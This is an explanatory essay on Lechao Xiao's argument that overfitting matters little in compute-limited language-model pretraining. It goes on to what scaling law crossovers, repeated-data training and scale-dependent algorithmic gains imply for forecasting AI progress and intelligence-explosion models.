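# What Lechao Xiao's scaling-centric view implies for forecasting AI progress

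## What Xiao argues about scale and generalization

The scaling-centric view holds that researchers who want a better language model should focus on training larger models with more computation, and worry much less than their predecessors did about models memorizing their training data. Lechao Xiao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, named the view. He began in harmonic analysis, a branch of pure mathematics, moved to the theory of deep learning, and now describes his focus as "scaling-centric machine learning". He makes the argument in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024), which he revised in February 2025 and presented in a talk of the same title at New York University on April 10, 2025.

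For decades, machine learning researchers had small datasets and more than enough computation to fit them. Their main worry was overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. With large language models, computation runs out before the text does. Xiao argues that habits researchers formed when data was scarce may do harm now that computation is the limit.

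### Basic terms

Compute here means the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Xiao measures it in exaflops, by which he means 10¹⁸ operations in total, not per second. A model's parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and tokens are the word fragments it is trained on. Compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

Loss measures a model's prediction error, so lower is better. Training loss is the error on the data used in training, and test loss is the error on unseen data. Hyperparameters are settings researchers choose before training. They include the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, and the batch size, which is the number of examples used in each update.

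A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates loss to compute, model size or data. Xiao uses the form

L(f) = a·fᵇ + c

where f is compute, b is negative, and c is the irreducible loss, the level that loss approaches as compute grows without limit. The point of such a curve, as Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain, is that a researcher can fit it to many cheap runs and forecast an expensive one. The best-known version takes its name from Chinchilla, a DeepMind model of 2022, and separates model size N from the number of training tokens D:

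L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the loss due to the unpredictability of language itself, the second term is the loss added by too small a model, and the third is the loss added by too little data. Compute-optimal training means choosing the N and D that give the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. The Chinchilla rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with one billion parameters would train on 20 billion tokens, which takes about 120 exaflops.

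### Three regimes

Xiao starts from an identity that is true of any model:

test loss = (test loss − training loss) + training loss

The bracketed difference is the generalization gap. The remaining term is the training loss, which Xiao calls the approximation error. His argument depends on which of the two is large.

When the dataset is small and models are modest in size, a model with too little capacity misses real patterns, and its training and test losses both stay high. More capacity lowers the training loss, but past some point the model starts to fit noise, the gap between the two losses widens, and test loss rises again. Test loss therefore forms a U when plotted against model size. Textbooks taught practitioners to aim for the bottom of the U with the help of regularization, a family of techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely.

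From about 2012, results in image recognition contradicted this picture. Networks with more parameters than they needed to fit every training example kept improving as they grew, so test loss fell a second time beyond the U. In this over-parameterized regime, training loss is negligible, and almost all of the test loss is the gap between the two. Regularization therefore stayed central to the field. Researchers even found unintended sources of it, such as the noise that small batches and large learning rates add to training.

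Xiao calls the third regime "skydiving". The training text is far too rich for the model to fit, so training loss stays well above its floor, and test loss falls along with it. In his runs on C4, a public collection of web text, the two curves stayed together while model size grew by a factor of 500 and compute by a factor of 250,000. Since there is no gap to close, test loss can fall only if training loss does. Part of the match between the curves is nearly automatic. If a model goes through its corpus once, every batch is new text, so the loss on that batch is already a kind of test, and the regime lasts as long as there is new text to train on.

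### The experiments

Xiao checked three regularization practices, each time with an image model for comparison. The first was L2 regularization, which adds a penalty for large parameters to the loss. He trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet photograph collection. Without the penalty, the network classified 85.6% of training images and 70.3% of test images correctly. With it, training accuracy fell to 80.7% and test accuracy rose to 76.4%. Regularizers are meant to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, and the penalty cut it from about 15 percentage points to about 4.

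He then trained four language models of 151 million parameters, one for each combination of L2 regularization and weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every update. Their final losses on held-out text were:

| | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Without L2 | 2.980 | 2.952 |
| With L2 | 2.975 | 2.983 |

L2 alone changed the loss by 0.005, which is hard to tell from chance with one run per setting. Weight decay alone helped more. Training and test loss tracked each other closely, so weight decay must have helped the model fit the data rather than narrowed a gap between the two losses, as a textbook regularizer would. Xiao does not fully explain how, and says the field needs an explanation.

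The conventional advice is to set the learning rate close to the highest value at which training stays stable. Xiao reproduced the reason for this advice on CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, where high and low rates both reached perfect training accuracy but the high rate gave fewer test errors. In language models, however, he found that the best rate was far below the highest stable one. This held when he changed the optimizer (the algorithm that computes the updates), removed weight decay, dropped the learning-rate schedule, or varied batch and model size. He acknowledges that other researchers had noticed this earlier.

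Xiao reports a similar contrast for batch size. On ImageNet, with the number of passes over the data fixed, smaller batches led to higher training error but lower test error. He then trained language models of 19 million and 151 million parameters with batch sizes from 16 to 1,024, searching 11 learning rates for each. Loss followed a U-shaped curve, with the smallest and largest batches both doing badly. He leaves the cause open.

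These models are small, and Xiao calls the L2 experiments preliminary. He also grants that the general conclusion "may be obvious to many", since methods for reducing overfitting help little when models don't overfit. We should probably read the experiments as a check on researchers' habits rather than a discovery. Deciding what should replace those habits is harder. Researchers used regularization as a guide to what to try, and small datasets let them train several models and keep the best. At the largest scale they may have the budget for only one run, and Xiao finds that the better method at small scale can become the worse one at large scale, a reversal he calls scaling law crossover.

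### Two exceptions

Xiao restricts the argument to pretraining, the first, general stage of training on large text collections, and to cases where the data exceed what the model can fit. He names two settings where that assumption may break, both of which matter more in 2026 than when he wrote.

Xiao sets aside post-training, the later stage that makes a raw text predictor useful, because its datasets can have fewer tokens than the model has parameters, which makes overfitting a risk again. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists the main post-training methods as fine-tuning on example answers, tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

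Post-training has grown a great deal since GPT-4. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that OpenAI scaled up pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and that leading developers then shifted towards large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of pretrained models. Lambert says complete post-training at the frontier is becoming unaffordable for most researchers, much as pretraining was at the start of 2023.

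Pretraining loss, the quantity Xiao studies, does not measure any of this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, and notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports some of Kaplan's figures. Three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3, a model trained to reason at length, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The test configurations differed, so the exact gaps deserve little weight, but a forecaster who had only the loss curve would have ranked the two OpenAI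 models in the wrong order.

It is less clear whether the old advice about overfitting applies again in post-training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, at equal compute, repeated passes over a smaller set of long worked solutions can work better than training on more unique examples. Reinforcement learning complicates the question further because the model keeps producing new text to learn from, which the ratio of tokens to parameters doesn't capture well.

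The other exception is a shortage of fresh data. Xiao writes that if compute keeps growing while the supply of good text does not, training could return to the U-shaped regime or the second descent, and traditional wisdom could become relevant again. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) think pretraining is likely to enter such a phase, with models making several passes over a finite dataset. Lovelace and colleagues say data is already the bottleneck, citing how heavily developers filter their text and how often they reuse the best of it.

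The scaling law that Lovelace and colleagues propose shows how overfitting comes back. They trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters and up to 16 passes over the data, and added one term to the Chinchilla law. In its simplest form, with U for the number of unique tokens and R for the number of extra passes, it reads:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/(U(1 + R))ᵝ + P·R·N/U

With a single pass, R is zero, so the last term vanishes and the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law. With repetition, the third term keeps falling because the model still learns something from text it has seen before. The last term rises with every extra pass, and rises faster when a large model is trained on little text. The constant P measures how badly a given training recipe overfits.

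They tested the idea by training the models that each law predicted would be best. With 500 million unique tokens and 10 exaflops, the Chinchilla law's choice reached a perplexity of 18.95 (perplexity is the exponential of loss, so lower is better). With 20 exaflops, its choice was a larger model trained for ten passes over the data, and perplexity worsened to 20.44. With the same 20 exaflops, the choice from a four-parameter version of the new law was a still larger model trained for only three passes, which reached 17.73.

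Regularization becomes useful again when repeated data brings back overfitting. Raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%. In single-pass training, the same change made loss worse at every compute budget. With 250 million unique tokens, the stronger setting overtook the standard one at about 3.2 exaflops, and by 10 exaflops its perplexity was 20.34 against 23.13. This fits Xiao's account, in which regularization hurts while text is fresh and helps after enough repetition. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on repeated data needed a weight decay of 3.2, against 1.6 for a 300-million-parameter one. Without that tuning, a researcher who sees a plateau on a chart could wrongly conclude that larger models are worse.

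Small batches also become useful again when training data is repeated. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) tuned each batch size separately on a pool of one billion tokens. The best batch was about 64 sequences, compared with 512 to 2,048 in public recipes for models of similar size. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, loss on held-out text was 2.977 with a batch of 64 and 3.124 with 512. Late in training, the larger batch had lower training loss but higher held-out loss, so the generalization gap had returned. Min thinks the noise of small batches probably acts as a regularizer here, an explanation Xiao found inadequate for single-pass training.

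None of these experiments comes near frontier scale, and the fitted constants may not carry over, but the direction of the results still matters for forecasts. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) fits a different formula, with separate terms for too small a model, too little training and overfitting. The formula implies that a fixed amount of data has a best model size, beyond which results get worse even with unlimited compute. Loss then cannot fall below a floor that is higher than the irreducible loss, and lowering that floor requires more data or a better training recipe.

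Xiao's claims about training bear on three questions that forecasters have to answer: how far they can extrapolate a scaling law, whether progress comes from compute or from algorithmic insight, and what they can predict about the largest models from theory and small experiments. In his paper, Xiao gives no timeline for AI progress, does not predict what future systems will be able to do, and does not claim that scale is enough for general intelligence.

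## How far a scaling law can be extrapolated

A forecaster might extrapolate a scaling law to predict what loss a training recipe will reach with more compute, which of two recipes will have the lower loss at that scale, or what the resulting model will be able to do. People often use one fitted curve for all three purposes, but the requirements are very different. A loss forecast that is 1% off is good enough for planning a training run but may be useless for choosing between two recipes that differ by half a percent. Neither the predicted loss nor the gap between recipes is enough to tell whether the model can write working software.

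### Xiao's failed forecast

Xiao's evidence is mainly about choosing between recipes. He compared two, Red and Blue. Red was a fairly standard transformer (the usual architecture for language models), with a learning-rate formula he had found by search. Blue used a gated activation function, which lets each layer control how much of a signal passes through, and made the layers around it wider. It also had four times Red's weight decay and normalized the gradients, which the optimizer uses to update the parameters, by dividing them by their typical size.

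In small tests, Blue had lower loss than Red and was less sensitive to the learning rate. "It seems we may have found an innovation," Xiao writes at that point. He then trained models with both recipes at increasing scales, growing width and depth together and using about 20 tokens per parameter. Blue's lead shrank, and Red overtook it somewhere between 200 and 300 exaflops.

This is a scaling law crossover, where the two scaling curves intersect. Xiao found two others, which he traces to poor rules for setting the learning rate and weight decay, but he cannot explain this one. Gradient normalization may be harmful at large scale, or the learning-rate formula may need to change when gradients are normalized. He expects crossovers to be common because every recipe includes choices about how its settings change with compute. If those choices aren't optimal at every budget, another recipe can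 probably overtake the original.

To see whether small runs could have predicted the crossover, Xiao fitted his usual curve, L(f) = a·fᵇ + c, to five runs of each recipe, none larger than 40 exaflops. Blue departed from its curve at around 300 exaflops, less than ten times the largest run in the fit, and Red departed from its curve at around 1,000 exaflops, less than thirty times. The fitted curves crossed between 4,000 and 5,000 exaflops, 13 to 25 times the compute at which the recipes actually crossed. A team using the curves to choose a recipe for a 1,000-exaflop run would have chosen Blue and ended up with the worse model.

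The curves captured the overall trend in loss, and Xiao calls the method naive. Five points are a weak test of a formula with three free constants, and he compared only one pair of recipes. He contrasts his result with OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which showed accurate extrapolations over factors of 1,000 and 10,000 in compute, though he says the techniques and conditions behind them remain unclear. The two results are compatible because OpenAI was forecasting a model it intended to build, while Xiao needed his curves to separate two recipes with similar losses. Developers also have more reason to publish forecasts that came true than ones that failed.

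Xiao's comparison extends to roughly 1,000 exaflops, or 10²¹ operations, which is far less compute than frontier models use. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, puts the largest known training run, for Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ operations, 500,000 times as much. Models released in 2026 did not necessarily use more. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a statement from Anthropic that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including post-training. Vladimir Nesov replies in a comment that the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more. Even 10²⁶ is 100,000 times Xiao's scale, so his test doesn't show how far a leading developer can extrapolate from its own runs, which are much larger and better tuned than his.

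Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a tenfold extrapolation covers about 17 months of growth, and a thirtyfold one covers about two years. Covering five years would require extrapolating by a factor of roughly 3,000.

### Why crossings are hard to predict

An invented example shows why two fairly good curves can give a very bad crossing point. Suppose recipes A and B have these losses, with compute f in arbitrary units:

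A = 2.0 + f^(−0.3)

B = 1.9 + 1.2·f^(−0.3)

At f = 1, A looks better, with a loss of 3.0 against B's 3.1, but B has the lower irreducible loss, so its loss must eventually fall below A's. The curves cross where 0.1 = 0.2·f^(−0.3), which gives f ≈ 10. If a researcher misjudges B's irreducible loss as 1.95, the equation becomes 0.05 = 0.2·f^(−0.3), and the predicted crossing moves to f ≈ 102. This mistake makes the forecast of B's loss at f = 1,000 only about 2.4% too high, but it moves the crossing by a factor of ten. If the researcher had put B's irreducible loss at 2.0, the predicted curves would never cross.

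Small runs reveal little about the irreducible loss because they end long before loss gets near it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) shows that a forecast's uncertainty widens with distance from the pilot runs even when the irreducible loss is known. Estimating the irreducible loss adds uncertainty, and errors in that estimate are correlated with errors in the other constants. A fit with too high an irreducible loss can still pass close to every point if its slope is also too steep.

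### Better tuning

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, attribute much of the poor reputation of small experiments to too little hyperparameter tuning. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. At each scale they sampled hyperparameter configurations at random. With 4 configurations per scale they could see no scaling law, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to fit reliably. With 64 the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it extrapolated accurately.

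Small models are more sensitive to their settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few settings on a tiny model may therefore miss the good ones by chance and record a higher loss than the model can achieve. A thorough search at that size takes relatively little compute, though. If data grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

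Poor tuning might explain what happened to Blue. Xiao warns that poor tuning can make researchers abandon good ideas, or promote weak ones after comparing them with a badly tuned baseline. But Lourie and colleagues did not test gradient normalization. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, Blue lost its lead at roughly 1.4 billion parameters, about five times the size of their largest model, so even a perfectly tuned search within their range might have stopped before the crossover.

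They are also cautious about long extrapolations. They fitted the same kind of law to independent samples of 128 runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, because the estimates of irreducible loss varied so much. If researchers extrapolate the curves for two recipes far enough, they are comparing two noisy estimates of irreducible loss.

The same thing happened when they compared two transformer designs, pre-norm and post-norm. Pre-norm puts the normalization layers, which keep signals at a stable size, before each main block of computation, and post-norm puts them after it. Pre-norm scaled better over the sizes they tried. When they gave each design its own irreducible loss, post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at some larger scale, but pre-norm stayed ahead when they assumed a shared value. They could not tell from the runs which assumption was right.

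Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm anyway, because it was easier to tune and did better near the data, where they trust the law most. The field also settled on this design, after about three years of work. The case shows that small experiments can support the right choice, but it is a weaker test than predicting an unknown winner, because Lourie and colleagues already knew which design had won.

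### A better formula

Some of the error comes from the formula itself. The Chinchilla law's separate terms for model size and data imply that the benefit of extra data does not depend on how large the model is. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, measured how loss changes when both grow and found that the benefit does depend on model size. Their law adds one exponent, k:

L(N, D) = E + (A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ)ᵏ

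When k = 1, the formula is the Chinchilla law. On the two main sets of training runs, the best value of k was between 0.31 and 0.45.

They tested the law on Farseer, a collection of runs with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. They sorted runs into 14 groups by the ratio of tokens to parameters, held out the eight runs with the most compute in each group, and fitted several formulas to the cheaper ones. These were the average errors on the 112 held-out runs:

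| Formula | All held-out runs | Runs near the compute-optimal ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Skaling | 0.60% | 0.88% |
| Farseer's own law, with nine constants | 0.80% | 1.20% |
| A separate power law for each ratio | 0.99% | 0.77% |
| Chinchilla | 2.34% | 3.47% |

The separate power law has the same form as the one Xiao used, and it outperformed all the other formulas near the compute-optimal ratio. His formula can evidently work well in a similar range of compute, which makes it more likely that his trouble came from the recipes or from having so few runs. Skaling's improvement over Chinchilla was uneven. On seven runs far outside the Farseer grid, Skaling's error was 2.31%, barely better than Chinchilla's 2.46%. On three distant runs from Videau and colleagues' own collection, Skaling's error was 0.70% and Chinchilla's was 5.17%. Chinchilla had fitted the interior of both collections very closely,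 so a good fit there is weak evidence of how well a formula extrapolates.

An average error of 0.60% is impressive for planning but less reassuring for choosing between recipes, since adding weight decay in Xiao's 151-million-parameter experiment improved loss by only about 0.9%. Errors that affect two recipes equally would cancel, but forecasters can't assume they will, because Blue and Red departed from their curves at different points.

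The new formula also leaves the irreducible loss uncertain. On Videau and colleagues' runs, the Chinchilla fit estimated it at 1.75 and the Skaling fit at 1.14. None of the runs was large enough for loss to level off, so the data could not distinguish a permanent floor from a term that was still falling slowly. The two estimates differ by 0.61, while in the invented example an error of 0.05 moved the crossing tenfold.

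### From loss to ability

Even a correct loss forecast does not tell us what the model will be able to do. Average performance over many tasks seems easier to predict than performance on individual tasks. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) gives a law that relates loss to average performance, and leaves the prediction of individual tasks to future work.

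Performance on individual tasks is much less regular. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing results and found that performance closely followed a linear scaling trend only 39% of the time. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Other researchers have found tasks on which ability appears suddenly, gets worse with scale, or gets worse before it improves. The 39% figure counts only linear trends, so some of the remaining tasks may still be predictable with a different curve, but a forecaster would have to know which curve to use before seeing the larger model.

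Loss is a better guide to ability when models share their pretraining data. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that changing the pretraining data substantially shifted the relationship between a model's loss on one dataset and its loss on others. Changing the tokenizer usually had a minor effect, and changing the architecture had little. Lourie and colleagues take this to mean that models with the same data and the same loss have the same abilities, even if nobody can predict what those abilities are. In their own comparison, they plotted accuracy on several simple tasks against loss, and pre-norm and post-norm models fell on the same line.

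That is enough for someone who only wants to improve a model, because a design that reaches every level of loss with less compute should also reach every ability with less compute. But it is less useful to someone forecasting the next generation of products, because developers can change their data as well as their designs, and Lourie and colleagues warn that changing the data breaks the link between loss and ability.

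Another approach is to predict scores directly from compute. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, did this for problems where the model has to write out a solution. They used Pythia, a public family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and two collections of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade school) and MATH (competitions). Their measure was the pass rate, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. They fitted

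−log(pass rate) = E + C₀/Cᵅ

where C is compute and the constants depend on k. They then hid the most expensive model and tried to predict its score from cheaper ones.

On GSM8K with 1 or 100 attempts, the forecasts became reliable once the fit included a model within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts, the limit was nearer a factor of 30. More attempts drove the troublesome floor, E, to zero but did not extend the useful range. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, frontier compute grows by a factor of 100 in a little under three years. Treating that as a general forecasting horizon would be risky, because the result comes from one family of fairly small models and 128 grade school problems.

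Schaeffer and colleagues also tried a formula that predicts the pass rate from the probability a model gives to a correct worked solution. Its constants stayed stable over about five orders of magnitude of compute, but its forecasts were about as accurate as the others. For a model that does not exist yet, a forecaster would first have to predict that probability.

All of this concerns pretrained models, but Kaplan's figures showed that post-training can raise ability while pretraining loss barely moves. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of this effect for open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. He held the perplexity of the underlying pretrained model fixed and tracked scores on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Scores still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval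 35% to 75%). A forecaster who watched only pretraining loss would have missed about half of the trend.

The size of that gap matters for policy as well as forecasting. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. He suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Anthropic objects that such a limit could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. It also notes that each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the published curves but not their levels. Ivanov calculates that a cap on perplexity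 could at most halve the pace of progress if his result carries over to closed frontier models, which he thinks is far from certain, especially if a cap leaves post-training and extra computation at the time of use as the only ways to improve.

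## Whether progress comes from compute or from algorithmic insight

Forecasters usually split progress in AI training into two parts: growth in compute, and improvement in what developers get out of each operation. They then multiply the two:

effective compute = training compute × software multiplier

A software multiplier of 10 means that a developer can now reach with 10²⁵ operations the performance that used to take 10²⁶. Software here includes better data as well as better algorithms. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the multiplier grows threefold, their product, effective compute, grows fifteenfold. On a logarithmic scale, a forecaster would credit compute with about 60% of that progress and software with 40%, and would expect the software part to continue if compute stopped growing.

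That expectation is safe only if an idea multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter illustrates this assumption with a chart of ability against the logarithm of compute, where a better method shifts the whole line sideways, parallel to the old one. Parallel lines never cross, so the assumption rules out the kind of crossover Xiao found. Blue beat Red in small runs and lost to it in large ones, so Blue's compute multiplier relative to Red must have started above 1 and ended below it. Xiao does not draw this inference himself. He was asking how researchers should choose a recipe, not how to divide past progress between compute and ideas.

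One crossover between two similar recipes would barely affect a forecast, but the effect would be large if the ideas behind most past progress also changed in value with scale.

### A gain that grows without a new idea

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match an older one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats this gain as a function of compute, f(C), instead of a single number. If the older method uses compute C, the newer one reaches the same loss with C/f(C). When f changes with C, the method is a scale-dependent improvement.

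Suppose that loss above the irreducible level falls as C^(−0.10) for an older method and as C^(−0.125) for a newer one, and that the two match at compute C₀. To equal the older method at compute C, the newer one needs compute C′ such that

(C′/C₀)^(−0.125) = (C/C₀)^(−0.10)

This gives C′/C₀ = (C/C₀)^0.8, so the gain is

f(C) = C/C′ = (C/C₀)^0.2

The newer method gives a 10x gain at 10⁵·C₀ and a 100x gain at 10¹⁰·C₀. Below C₀ it performs worse than the older method, so a researcher who tested it only at that scale would discard it.

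Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1x a year for the training compute of notable AI models. If C, the compute the older method would need, grows at that rate, the gain in this example rises by about 33% a year (4.1^0.2 ≈ 1.33) without any new ideas. A developer who has already switched, and whose own compute grows 4.1x a year, would measure a rise of about 42%. If compute growth slowed to 2x a year, the 42% would drop to 19%, and if compute stopped growing, the gain would stop growing too. A forecaster using the usual accounting would record the whole rise as software progress and project it forward.

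### Where past gains came from

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made pretraining language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the sources of that gain. They changed one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as the activation function, normalization, optimizer or encoding of word order, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. A modern Transformer with all of them was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network commonly used for language before the Transformer.

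Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7x, so the improvements partly overlap, and adding up announced breakthroughs can overstate progress. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that frontier companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and once in a while 10x. Ten independent gains of 1.2x would multiply to about 6x, but the total would be smaller if they overlapped as the improvements above did.

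Even with generous published estimates for better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the model for each token), the total gain came to about 76x. To look for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. Loss above the irreducible level fell with an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss target of 3.4, and 29 times as efficient at a harder target of 2.5. Reverting four later refinements to the Transformer barely changed its exponent, so those refinements seem to act like constant multipliers.

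The other scale-dependent change was a correction to a scaling rule. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of their extra compute on larger models. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times the compute would train a model about 29 times larger on 3.5 times as much data. Chinchilla's corrected rule would increase both about tenfold. The two rules perform similarly at around 10²⁰ operations but diverge as compute grows. A formula from Gundlach and colleagues puts the gain from Chinchilla's rule at 3.7x at 2023 compute levels and roughly 100x at 10²⁶ operations. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's team had studied. This case resembles the two crossovers that Xiao blames on poor scaling rules.

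Extrapolated to 1.3×10²² operations, their level for 2023, the gains multiply as follows:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, using Kaplan's rule | 352x |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7x |
| Scale-independent improvements | 2.6x |
| Total | about 3,360x |

The first two rows make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is smaller than the 22,000x estimate by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues think algorithms may have improved by only 20x for a developer working with 10¹⁶ operations, less than the 32x they would expect from ten years of Moore's law.

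The measured rate of progress also depends on the method a forecaster compares against. In one analysis, the efficiency of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with ever more compute rises about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. It doesn't rise at all relative to ordinary Transformers, because the analysis assumes that mixture-of-experts gives a 2x gain at every scale. That assumption may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one estimate of 7x at 10²² operations and another of 20x at 10²⁰, and in both the gain grows with compute. If it does, efficiency also rises relative to ordinary Transformers, and even more of the historical gain depends on scale.

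The largest Transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation to 2023 covers about five orders of magnitude, whereas Xiao's curves went wrong within a factor of thirty. The result is also very sensitive to the gap between the two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed that gap by 25% in either direction, holding the losses at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. They concede that researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and never did the same for LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap.

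The upward trend seems more secure than the total. The rise from 7.9x to 29x lies in or near the range they trained. Their estimate for the Transformer at 2017 compute levels, about 77x, is close to the 60x that Ho and colleagues attribute to the same change. Josephson's team reached a similar view. On a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, three scale-independent improvements together gave 3.5x, compared with 10x to 50x for the Transformer at large scale. But the team took the larger figures from the literature and did not run its own tests at several scales.

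### Faster estimates, and better data

The reconstructed gains amount to about 2.1x a year, but total software progress may be much faster. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a guess of about 10x a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. The error bars on the published estimates it collects together span about 1.1x to 300x a year. Total software progress is hard to measure because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. One of the essayist's own papers also assumed that every lab had equally good software at any given date, which Parker Whitfill has argued could have overstated the growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

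Efficiency gains of 10x a year are hard to explain by new algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, which at that rate implies a million-fold gain, yet their designs are fairly similar. Beren Millidge argues that most of the improvement came from data. Developers moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they wanted models to do well. The essay's author finds this plausible, partly because models had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which a scale-dependent algorithm would not explain.

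Some of the largest gains from data depend partly on how researchers count compute. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, and a developer trying to build the world's most capable model has no better one to learn from. Distillation may therefore help followers catch up much more than it helps the leader advance.

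Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and excluded post-training, so their study can't settle how much either contributed. Gains from data could also depend on scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cited by Forethought, reports that filtering helps at small amounts of compute but becomes counterproductive with enough of it, which would be another crossover. Gains from reinforcement learning may depend on scale too, because a model must already succeed some of the time for there to be successes to reinforce. Forethought expects reinforcement learning's value to grow with scale but says there is no conclusive evidence.

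### AI that does AI research

The split between compute and ideas matters most for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, become better researchers as a result, and improve it faster still. In a common model of this loop, doubling the total research effort to date multiplies compute efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, progress can keep accelerating without more hardware, and if r is below 1, progress slows. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

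Researchers estimate r by comparing past research effort with past software progress. If larger training runs produced some of that progress, these estimates are too high because they attribute it all to research effort. But many estimates also assume that software improved by only 3x a year, and r would be higher if the true rate were 10x. The Epoch AI essay argues that, on balance, the evidence makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

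If the most valuable ideas can be recognized only in large runs, compute limits automated researchers as well as human ones, because an AI system that came up with a thousand such ideas a day would still have to test them. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces a model's memory use. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, and its benefits became clear only as models grew.

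Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer projects now run at the frontier. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading labs may use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains. That is reasonable, but it weakens the bottleneck argument for those labs. If mid-sized runs provide enough information, a lab with many chips could make many discoveries before it needed a bigger frontier run.

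Forethought also gives an opposing interpretation, in which each new level of compute may open up ideas that were useless or invisible before. The number of ideas available at one level would then be a poor guide to the number at the next. An intelligence explosion that began when developers could train with 10³² operations might produce many algorithms that nobody could have used at 10²⁷. Larger runs would also make good ideas easier to recognize. If the Transformer were first invented today, even a bad implementation would stand out, because its advantage over an LSTM is so large at current scale.

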